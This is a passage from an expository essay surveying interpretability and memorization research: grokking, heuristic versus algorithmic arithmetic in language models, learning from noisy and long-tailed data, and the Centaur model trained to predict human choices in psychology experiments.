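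Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is a patchwork of tricks in the sense used here. Deleting all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95 per cent to 66 per cent on average. The other rules made up for much of the deleted rule's contribution. When the model made mistakes, it had relevant rules, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly too weak.

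There was also no sign of an algorithm taking over from the tricks during training, as one does in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually, and deleting the relevant ones ruined accuracy at every stage. But the model was already good at arithmetic by step 23,000, so the comparison can't show what happened earlier.

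In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to an algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models place each number on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a line that tracks its size, which together form a helix. As in the small networks that add by rotation, the models seem to combine the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

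Kantamneni and Tegmark supported this with interventions. Inserting a fitted helix for one of the numbers had about 86 per cent of the effect of inserting the model's real internal state. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use. The evidence for rotation was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which got 98 per cent of sums right, than in the other two models, which got about 80 per cent.

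### One mechanism at two levels

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models alone can't explain why their accounts differ. Much of the difference is in the level of description. Nikankin and colleagues would say that a neuron that responds when the answer ends in 8 follows a trick, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it responds to a position on the circle that repeats every ten numbers. A large collection of such tricks can amount to an algorithm, because enough rules about remainders can single out one answer, much as in the Chinese remainder theorem.

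They do disagree about whether the model first calculates the sum in one place. If so, the neurons that follow simple rules are only the last stage of a general mechanism. Otherwise, each neuron picks out its own pattern from the two original numbers, and the model adds using only this patchwork of patterns. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the two accounts by following addition through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B.

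*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) provides some evidence for the patchwork. In a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic, a linear probe could read the last digit of each number being added but could barely read the last digit of the sum. The researchers conclude that a model can organize numbers neatly without having a rule that extends addition beyond its training range. But this model is much smaller than the ones in the dispute, so it may work differently.

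The tricks at least carry over between different ways of writing a problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and computer code. A compact set of neurons carried out much of the calculation in all three forms, and deleting these neurons hurt performance in each. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the success to the failure corrected over 97 per cent of errors in addition and subtraction. That figure may overstate how much the copying repairs, because many of these neurons respond to the answer itself, so copying their activity could amount to supplying it.

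This is a problem for Pope's deletion test, because Naganna and colleagues found that deleting the shared neurons caused widespread damage even though those neurons held a collection of simple rules. A feed could likewise reuse one set of tricks for almost all its users without having a unified model of their psychology.

Comparing quantities shows the contrast between tricks and a law more clearly. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, one can convert both to centimetres and compare 110 with 120. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) found that models with 4 to 32 billion parameters rely less on conversion than on two separate cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In this example the cues disagree, because 110 cm has the larger number and 1.2 m has the larger unit. The models'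 accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger, but fell sharply when the two were close and the cues disagreed.

For the closest comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference in size explained only 2 per cent of the variation in one model's preferences. The two cues, coded only as which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76 per cent. Changing the parts of the model's internal state that correspond to the cues also changed its answers in the expected direction.

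The cues are very close to the exact rule, which is to add the full difference between the numbers to the full difference between the units, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The models had both cues but seemed to combine them too coarsely. In Anna's case, the cues might be how much she dislikes the politician and how doubtful the story is. A network that had learned both would do well whenever they agreed, but could still fail on the hoax.

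### Model size and training time

These networks may have been too small, or trained too briefly. The orbit transformer is small for a language model, but it was trained with weight decay for 25 passes through 20 billion tokens. Nanda and colleagues' network needed about 14,000 passes through its data to finish grokking, but it had only a few thousand sums to learn from and had memorized them first. The orbit network already predicted new solar systems almost perfectly, so more training could barely have reduced its error. Still, 25 passes are too few to rule out that weight decay would eventually have favoured Newton's law, if the law needed smaller parameters than the network's existing solution.

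Network size alone doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a simplified test with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that making a network with 7,000 bins 24 times as wide helped little, and extra data brought diminishing returns. Cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the network's map of space. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

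The arithmetic results lead to a similar conclusion. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of tricks in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as Llama3-8B. But all the models they studied read multi-digit numbers as single symbols, so they can't use the school method of working digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read each digit separately might work differently. A feed that receives posts and accounts as arbitrary ID numbers is limited in a similar way.

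Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three much larger models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions in five solar systems, with ten force values for each, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the laws they implied was Newton's. These models can state Newton's law on request, so they failed to recognize that it applied. Similarly, a system could learn a good account of embarrassment from novels and psychology textbooks and not use it to predict what Anna will share.

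Broader training may help more than size. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video models that had learned only to predict images. Given two seconds of history, five of six models with broad earlier training reproduced all three levels of physical behaviour in the test. Two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely but failed on new poses and scenes. The paper also notes that a wrong video can come from a wrong starting state even when the model has learned the law. Similarly, a network with a sound model of human psychology would mispredict Anna if it didn't know that she had heard about the hoax.

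Models that reason in writing can also write down that 1.2 m is 120 cm and then compare two plain numbers, so the text contains the exact rule even if each small step relies on tricks. Sasaki and colleagues studied only short answers, partly because it is harder to locate a comparison that a model spreads over many written steps.

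## Noisy and uneven data, and training at large scale

The arithmetic tables that produced grokking contained no mistakes, every number in them appeared many times, and the networks trained on them thousands of times. Data about people contain errors, such as taps on the wrong button, and include some kinds of people only once. A large model may also see most of its training data only once. Each of these differences affects whether a general mechanism replaces memorized answers or exists alongside them.

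### Arithmetic with wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a 500-neuron network on half of the table for addition modulo 97, with 35 per cent of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned to add and got nearly all the withheld sums right. It also memorized the exceptions, reproducing nearly all of its training answers, including some 1,600 wrong ones.

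The network used different neurons for addition and for memorizing wrong answers. Neurons that help with addition have weights that repeat at one frequency, so Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how strongly a single frequency dominated its weights. When they deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest scores, the network stopped reproducing the memorized wrong answers but could still add. When they started with the highest scores, it could no longer add but still reproduced the wrong answers. Pope's deletion test works well here, but only because the researchers already knew what an adding neuron looks like.

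With enough weight decay, the network first grokked in the usual way and reached high accuracy on both the training answers and the withheld sums. Later, its accuracy on the training answers fell suddenly to about 65 per cent, because it now gave the true sums instead of the errors it had memorized. With still more weight decay, the parameters kept shrinking until the network could no longer get either the training answers or the withheld sums right.

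A network can also learn a rule without its answers showing it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks for 200,000 passes on addition modulo 113 with up to 80 per cent of the training answers wrong. They then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. What remained got almost all the withheld sums right, even at 80 per cent noise. The discarded part held most of the memorized errors, which had masked the rule in the full networks' answers.

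Liu and Lu also tried to separate whole neurons into those that add and those that memorize, using a method that requires no knowledge of the task. This improved accuracy on withheld sums, but less than filtering the frequencies did, because many neurons contributed to both adding and memorizing.

Early in training, Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones, and the same thing happened with handwritten digits. This is hard to reconcile with Pope's account of training. If circuits that serve many examples get the most reinforcement, a network should learn the regular right answers before the random wrong ones. Liu and Lu suggest that each wrong answer can produce a larger update than each right one, at least when every update uses the whole dataset.

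A feed that predicts strangers' behavior badly could therefore still contain a good model of psychology, hidden by accidental details memorized from its training data. That model would be hard to find, though, because Liu and Lu's filter relied on knowing that the rule would take the form of waves.

The noise in these experiments was also unusually harmless. Even when 80 per cent of the answers are wrong, the true sum appears 20 per cent of the time and each wrong answer only about 0.7 per cent, so the true sum is still the most common answer. But mistakes in data about people often lean in one direction. If an app places a video where users rest their thumbs, accidental taps make it look as if users like whatever appears there. The rule "people like what is in that spot" is compact and also predicts new users' taps, so neither weight decay nor more data would remove it.

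### Rare people and rare situations

Every exception in a corrupted arithmetic table is a mistake, so the network loses nothing of value by forgetting it, but an exception in data about people may be an unusual person. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a survey of research on memorization, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods often fail to distinguish unusual but valid examples from noise, so attempts to suppress the noise also discard the unusual examples.

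Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that the best predictor often has to memorize both. He counts an answer as memorized if the network tends to get it right only when that example is in its training data:

memorization = P(right after training with the example) − P(right after training without it).

For example, if these probabilities are 95 and 10 per cent, the score is 0.85.

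Suppose one user in the training data skips every video without subtitles. This user may be deaf, in which case many future users will behave the same way. Or the user's phone may have a broken speaker, and then the pattern will help predict the behavior of hardly anyone else. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Now suppose a network trains on 1,000 users, of whom 100 are each the only member of their type in the data. Fifty of these types each make up a thousandth of the population, and the other fifty each make up a millionth. Memorizing the more common types helps the network with 5 per cent of future users. Memorizing the very rare ones helps with only 0.005 per cent, but does almost no harm. Since the network can't tell the more common types from the very rare ones, it should memorize all 100.

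A learner can lose a lot of accuracy by not fitting examples that are the only one of their type. Feldman considered 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent are the only one of their type. A learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible learner gets about 15 per cent of cases wrong.

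The argument assumes that the learner can't work out the rare cases from the common ones. When the task is addition, it can, which is why a network that has grokked gets sums right that never appeared in its training data. A network with a good enough model of psychology might likewise predict that a deaf person will skip a video without subtitles, even if its training data contained no example of this. In that case, rare types of people would be a reason to expect a unified psychology, because tricks based on common types would fail for them. If the network can't learn such a model, the same people are a reason to expect a lookup table. Feldman's mathematics can't determine whether the rare cases can be worked out from the common ones when the data is about people.

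Experiments that block memorization show how much a network relies on it. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) also gave every training image a random label. An extra output layer was trained to predict this label from the network's internal features, which is possible only if the features identify individual images. The researchers then penalized the network whenever the extra layer succeeded.

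On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, this raised accuracy on new images by 1.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a much smaller collection, it lowered accuracy, partly because some CIFAR test images are near-copies of training images, which rewards memorization. But the benefit on ImageNet also disappeared when Becker and colleagues trained on small fractions of the collection.

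They then used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images. With memorization blocked, the network did not learn classes with fewer than 80 images. The penalty in this test was ten times as strong as the one that had worked best on the full dataset, so a weaker one might have let the network learn more of the rare classes. The result is still a reason for caution about using regularization to produce a unified model of human psychology, because a penalty that removes memorized answers can leave a network that models the majority well but fails to model a small group.

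### Combining memorized cases

Memorizing cases can also help a network handle situations it has never seen. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves this for a simple model that adds up the effects of separate features. The model can learn the effect of a feature that appears only once in the training data, and then predict cases that combine several such features, even if they never occurred together.

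Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to add the digits in three handwritten images, with nines much rarer than the other digits. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results did well on unseen combinations that included nines. A network that processed all three images together did much worse. In another test, the researchers added characters from other alphabets and showed each kind exactly once. Networks that processed the images separately could handle new inputs containing two of these characters if they had memorized the training data. Those trained with strong weight decay did not memorize it and performed far worse.

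A feed might therefore learn from one user that bereaved people avoid jokes, and from another that new parents are awake at four in the morning, and correctly predict how a bereaved new parent will behave. This solution combines stored cases using a shared procedure, so it generalizes to more cases than a lookup table. It works well when the effects add up.

A network can't predict Anna's response to the hoax just by adding up effects. With a fixed penalty for "hoax" and a fixed bonus for "dislike", it would still predict that she shares the accusation if she dislikes the politician enough. It has to represent how her belief changes the effect of her dislike.

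### One pass or thousands

Nanda and Lieberum trained their network for 40,000 passes through fewer than 4,000 sums. Developers of large language models usually make about one pass through a vast body of text. In a single pass, nearly every example is new, so a stored answer is seldom useful again and the training loss itself rewards general rules. This removes much of the reason for a delay between memorizing and generalizing.

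Even in arithmetic, the delay becomes less reliable as the table grows. Song and Ye predicted from measurements on smaller tables that no size of network would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. They then tested moduli of 197 and 199, and at every network size they tried, at least one of ten runs generalized without the delay.

A feed's network may train on each click only once, but the same person can appear in its data thousands of times. A single pass through the data therefore reduces memorization of individual clicks much more than memorization of individual people.

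Weight decay also has a different role when data don't repeat. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared billion-parameter models trained with and without it. Some were ordinary models, which predict text one token at a time, and others were diffusion models, which fill in hidden parts of a text. In one pass through 96 billion tokens, weight decay helped neither kind, and the loss fell faster without it. But diffusion models trained on one billion tokens repeated 96 times finished with better results if they used weight decay.

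Training on repeated data seems to need more regularization than developers normally use. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that the common regularization setting of 0.1 did not stop ordinary models from overfitting repeated data, and that results improved as the setting rose to 0.5. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports large gains from strong weight decay in models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

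These studies mostly measure loss, which can miss changes in what a network has learned. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that language models trained with larger weight decay gained more from later training on specific tasks. Their internal representations were also easier to separate with linear rules. Weight decay may therefore affect the kind of solution a large model reaches even when the loss barely changes, but these results don't show that it replaces tricks with a unified mechanism.

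### When the data no longer fit

Limited capacity can also push a network away from memorizing. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At this rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while the text used to train one recent model of that size takes up about 7,000 gigabytes.

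With real text, they had to separate memorization from general knowledge of the language, so they compared the trained model with a reference model that had learned from much more text. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs only 60, they count the 40 bits saved as memorization of that passage.

On small datasets, the models stored more as the dataset grew, until they reached capacity. Their predictions on new text got worse just before that point and improved after it, a pattern known as double descent. Once past capacity, the models also memorized less about individual passages. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store every example separately has to share information between examples. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training data word for word no more often than passages they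 had never seen.

Morris and colleagues say that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. They compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, so they mean something different from the delayed jump in arithmetic, which happens within a single network as training continues. Still, the result supports the second step of the argument, that storing separate answers takes too much capacity when there are enough examples.

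Whether a feed reaches this point depends on its size. The lookup table for a million people's answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions is a billion bits, which would fit in a network with about 280 million parameters. For a billion people, the network would need about 280 billion parameters.

Even a feed that runs out of capacity might share only tricks between its users. Morris and colleagues measured how much the models had stored about particular passages and how well they predicted new ones, and a set of separate tricks can do well on both measures.

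### Looking for grokking in a language model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalization in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, from its main training run. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each version to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

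The researchers found no single moment at which the whole model switched from memorizing to generalizing. Different groups of passages reached a low loss at different times, and performance on related test questions improved after a delay that varied by group. They call this local grokking. The groups that took longest to learn tended to have the longest delays. Performance on mathematics and programming improved only after the model had learned many more passages than it needed to improve on common sense.

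In nearly single-pass training, low loss on a passage doesn't necessarily mean the model has memorized it, because the loss can become low before the model has trained on that passage at all. The researchers acknowledge this and attribute it to the model combining what it has learned from other text, which earlier work might have called generalization. So the delay may be between two kinds of generalization, first predicting familiar sorts of text and later answering test questions, rather than between memorization and generalization.

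The researchers grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and kept doing so, which also exaggerates how sudden the changes were. Just before that point, the model must have got every question in the group wrong, so the group's accuracy is guaranteed to jump, and the delay before the jump is more informative than the jump itself.

Li, Fan and Zhou also examined what changed inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The experts that a passage uses, layer by layer, form its pathway. The researchers measured the distance between two pathways by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. If one passage uses experts 3, 7 and 2 in successive layers and another uses 3, 5 and 2, the distance is 1.

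Early in training, most passages took almost the same route through the model. The routes diverged as the model learned individual passages, then converged again after the loss had levelled off. They converged most in the early layers and became more varied in the last layer. In all four subjects, shorter distances between routes went with better test scores, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98, while the training loss tracked the scores much less closely.

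This is the best evidence in a large model for something like a hidden change from separate solutions to shared ones. But the correlations come from at most ten saved versions, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly. A model that relies on a patchwork of tricks could also have shared routes, since it can use the same tricks for many passages, as Naganna and colleagues found with arithmetic in different forms.

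Grammar allows a cleaner test because its rules are compact and researchers can tell when a model breaks one. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the contrast, and used the model's exposure to such phrases in place of the usual split between training and test data.

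In one study, a model showed delayed generalization for five kinds of grammatical rule. Most of the improvement in how compactly it could encode the held-out examples came during the delay, which fits the compression account. Afterwards, its internal representations were also better at predicting whether a sentence was grammatical. Grammar is a regularity in what many people do, so it is closer to human psychology than clock arithmetic. But speakers of a language share grammar far more exactly than beliefs or desires.

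### Many small jumps

In a later comment on the post with Lieberum, Nanda warned against treating grokking as a key to how language models learn, calling it a "fragile and transitionary state" that appears only when the training settings are just right. The network generalizes immediately with slightly more data and only memorizes with slightly less.

A network can still improve suddenly when generalization isn't delayed. Nanda and Lieberum trained a network to add pairs of five-digit numbers, of which there are ten billion. With 700 examples, the network memorized them and generalized much later. With an endless supply of new examples, it generalized without that delay but still learned each digit of the answer in a separate sudden improvement. The total loss, which combines all the digits, fell more gradually than the loss on any one of them.

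They speculated that the smooth loss curves of large models are the sum of many small jumps like these. If a model learns a thousand skills, each suddenly but at a different time, and each removes a thousandth of the avoidable loss, the total loss will seem to fall steadily. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found support for this by splitting the loss across groups of examples and across directions in which the parameters changed. This revealed separate breakthroughs hidden in the overall curve, in both ordinary language and synthetic data.

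A smooth curve is therefore no evidence against sudden changes inside a system that trains on people. But many small jumps don't amount to a unified psychology. The best-documented jump in large language models is the formation of induction heads, which Nanda and Lieberum describe as appearing during a short stretch of training in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Like the general circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced, an induction head predicts that whatever followed the current token before will follow it again, a rule that is only a trick when applied to people.

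Nanda expects "true reasoning" to be a mixture of many circuits, each with its own transition. In a reply to a reader, Nanda said that in a realistic task, different circuits would need very different amounts of data to grok. A feed might then have more than enough examples for a model to learn that people return favours, but far too few for it to learn what they do with an accusation they know is a hoax.

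## Models trained to predict human behaviour

Psychology experiments offer a more direct test than arithmetic or grammar because they record what people chose and what they saw just before choosing. Most experiments address one narrow question, but in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model, Centaur, on data from 160 of them.

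### One model for 160 experiments

The Psych-101 dataset contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, written out as text. A typical record gives the instructions and then a line for each turn, recording, for example, which of two slot machines the participant picked and how many points they got. Other experiments test memory, planning or learning to sort objects into categories.

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained on ordinary text. They left its parameters unchanged and added small parts called adapters, equal to 0.15 per cent of its size, which they trained to predict what participants chose.

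The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the participant actually made. On people outside the training data, Centaur's loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 64, 56 and 57 per cent, respectively, for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

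New people in a familiar experiment are a fairly mild test, much like new pairs of familiar numbers in clock arithmetic, so Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on new experiments. One replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, and Centaur still predicted best. Another gave participants three slot machines, where the closest training experiment had two. Centaur's loss was 0.42, Llama's was 0.62, and a specialized model fitted to the two-machine version did much worse, at 0.98. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

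Binz and colleagues present this as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Prospect theory, a leading account of how people weigh gains and losses, doesn't cover how they learn, plan or explore. The psychologist Allen Newell argued in 1990 that only unified theories could make sense of psychology's growing number of findings. A model that predicts behaviour in any experiment would at least give such a theory something to explain, but Binz and colleagues leave developing the theory as the next step.

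### Reading the task or continuing a pattern

Centaur might do well simply by predicting that each participant will keep to their habits. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could beat specialized models when it saw only a participant's past choices and nothing about the task.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four when Liu and Ding removed the instructions, and again when they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. It beat the specialized models on two tasks when given only the list of past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

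That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In one task, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Even without the instructions, each line still described the tree, the decision and the points, so a careful reader could work out the task. The false order is also an odd test for a model meant to predict participants, because the record that follows it shows someone who plainly isn't obeying, and Centaur should predict that this person will go on disobeying. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text in every comparison. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the study had not refuted the broader programme but had shifted the burden of proof.

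Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more thorough version of the test. They trained smaller models in the same way as Centaur and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. At each step they measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

| What the model could read | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
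| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The layout of each turn, with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

Hiding the content of what participants saw, including feedback, caused 75.7 per cent of the total drop. So on average across the experiments, past choices alone can't explain how well these models predict.

The figure probably overstates how much the models had learned from that content. A model with no useful information can still give every option equal probability, so a model that does worse than that is making confident mistakes. The placeholders may have confused models that had never trained on such text.

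*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from a different field. It compares Centaur with Llama on nine studies in which people read computer code and answered questions about it. Centaur predicted their answers better in seven. Removing participants' earlier answers hurt Llama's predictions more than Centaur's. We would expect the opposite if the extra training had mainly taught Centaur to continue participants' habits. But Centaur's lead was large even when neither model could see the question or the code, so part of it came from having learned what form an answer should take.

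None of this rules out a patchwork of tricks. For example, the rule "stay with a machine that has just given points, and otherwise switch" depends entirely on feedback. Hiding the points would therefore ruin it, even though it doesn't represent what the player believes about the machines.

### Predicting a person and behaving like one

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than producing a whole series of choices like theirs. Suppose a participant picks slot machine A fifty times and then slot machine B fifty times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulation that used this rule to generate its own choices would never switch machines.

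Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur make its own choices between two slot machines. One paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after fifty turns the payout rates swapped. People and animals usually change machines within several turns of such a swap. Centaur adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it stayed with the worse machine to the end. Llama, which had predicted individual choices less accurately, adapted more. In a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a specialized model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

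Binz and colleagues had run simulations of this kind themselves, with better results. In a game that measures how much people explore, Centaur scored an average of 54.1 to people's 52.8, and it explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left. Nobody has explained the difference. This kind of failure matters little for a system that only has to predict the next click, because the user's real behaviour keeps correcting it.

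Centaur also lacks some ordinary human limits. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times and found that both differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), they argue that a model could pass such tests and still explain nothing, because predicting behaviour is different from explaining it.

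*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur as heading towards a model of "behavior *sans* cognition". A real theory of the mind rules out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a model like Centaur could learn that pattern if the data contained it.

This is a fair objection to calling Centaur a theory, but it is weaker evidence about what the model has learned from real people. The small arithmetic networks could also memorize random answers, yet researchers who looked inside them found that they had learned a general way to add. Binz and colleagues leave a closer study of Centaur's internal workings to future work. They did find that its internal activity predicts human brain activity better than Llama's does, but this correlation doesn't identify a mechanism.

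*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr et al., 2026) argues that the 160 experiments are really one task, in which Centaur always reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues. This describes Centaur's training well, but it would equally describe a network that contained a complete theory of psychology, because that network would also be finishing stories. We therefore can't tell from the argument which kind of solution Centaur has found.

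### The noise ceiling

People don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could achieve given this randomness.

Suppose Anna accepts a certain bet 70 per cent of the time, and nothing in the data indicates when. A model does best by giving acceptance a probability of 70 per cent, for an average loss of 0.61. Guessing 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, which is only 0.08 worse, and an overconfident 90 per cent gives 0.76. If a simple trick already reaches 0.62, the best possible theory of Anna could reduce the loss by only 0.01.

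The highest accuracy a model can reach also depends on the information it is given. If Anna accepts the bet whenever she is in a good mood, a record of her moods would make her far more predictable.

Researchers rarely know how accurately behaviour can be predicted, so they estimate the limit with a flexible network. Anything the network predicts reliably on new data must be predictable. Oh and Gobet think this is the proper use for models like Centaur, which they don't regard as theories of the mind. They cite a network trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game four-in-a-row. The network revealed consistent errors in a psychological model of how the players planned ahead.

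A network's accuracy at predicting human behaviour gives only a lower bound on how predictable people are. When several networks stop improving at the same accuracy, they may have reached the limit of human predictability, or they may share a weakness.

### More people or more kinds of situation

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Model size hardly affected how well they predicted new people's behaviour in familiar experiments. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched a reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur when they had larger adapters than it did. In one family of models, training on Psych-101 reduced the smallest model's loss by 0.203. After training, a model 23 times as large had a loss only 0.019 lower than the smallest model's.

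Adding more participants didn't help much either. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the data, their largest model's loss fell by less: 0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

The models differed much more on eighteen new experiments than on the familiar ones. Eight comparable models had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on the familiar experiments and between 0.788 and 1.033 on the new ones. Within the same family, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the loss by 0.014 on familiar experiments and by 0.104 on new ones.

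This pattern suggests that training on more people of the same kind doesn't force a network to find a deeper model. Once it can predict how people play a game with two slot machines, it learns little from another thousand players. This matches the case in the earlier description-length example where a unified psychology barely shortens the description of each person.

More kinds of situation might have a different effect, because a trick that works for slot machines may fail for promises or insults. Oh and Gobet suspect that the variety of situations matters more than the number of people, but they didn't test this. Every subset of their data included all 160 experiments, and only the number of people in each varied. A direct test would be to train models on 20, 40, 80 and 160 kinds of experiment, keep the total number of choices the same, and compare the models on experiments that none of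 them had seen.

Training on Psych-101 also does little to push a model towards a unified picture of any one person. Each record covers one participant in one experiment, so the model can't learn whether someone who gambles boldly also trusts strangers. A social media feed records how the same user responds to news, jokes and friends' holidays. These are more varied than a slot-machine game, although every response is an action on a screen.

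Centaur's adapters have about ten trainable parameters for every choice in Psych-101, so limited capacity didn't force it to compress the data. Binz and colleagues trained it for a single pass and found that longer training led to overfitting, where a model fits its training data better but predicts new data worse. Grokking in arithmetic occurs after overfitting, and Centaur wasn't trained long enough to test whether a similar change would follow.

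### Psychology learned from text

Any psychology Centaur contains may come mostly from Llama's original training. Before Llama was trained on any of Psych-101, its loss was already 0.58, almost as good as the 0.56 of models that experts had built to predict human behaviour. Its original training data included a vast amount of text by and about people, presumably including some psychology.

Oh and Gobet's results fit this explanation. Larger models predicted new experiments better even before the extra training, and they kept most of that advantage afterwards. The best model without the extra training had 14 billion parameters. All fourteen models with the extra training beat it on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

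*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) reports a similar result for the two-step task, a well-known experiment in which an early choice affects which rewards a participant can reach later. In some comparisons, language models with no special training on the task, given only a description of its structure, predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur still improved on its starting model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The extra training may have taught it new psychology, or made it better at using what it had already learned to predict experimental participants.

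The same study compared language models before and after developers trained them as assistants. The assistants predicted people less accurately in almost every comparison. Within one family of models, the versions without assistant training improved from one generation to the next, and their lead over the assistants grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations. The study ruled out one explanation, that the assistants had the right answers but were too sure of them.

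Ordinary text may therefore test the argument from grokking better than Psych-101 does. It covers far more people and kinds of situation, from love letters to court judgments. But it is much harder to tell what a model has learned from it, because the text includes explanations of why people do things. A network can learn the phrase "she was too embarrassed to admit it" from a novel without inferring embarrassment from anyone's behaviour.

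### Whether the mind itself is unified

Psychologists disagree about step 3 of the argument, the claim that people share a compact psychology.

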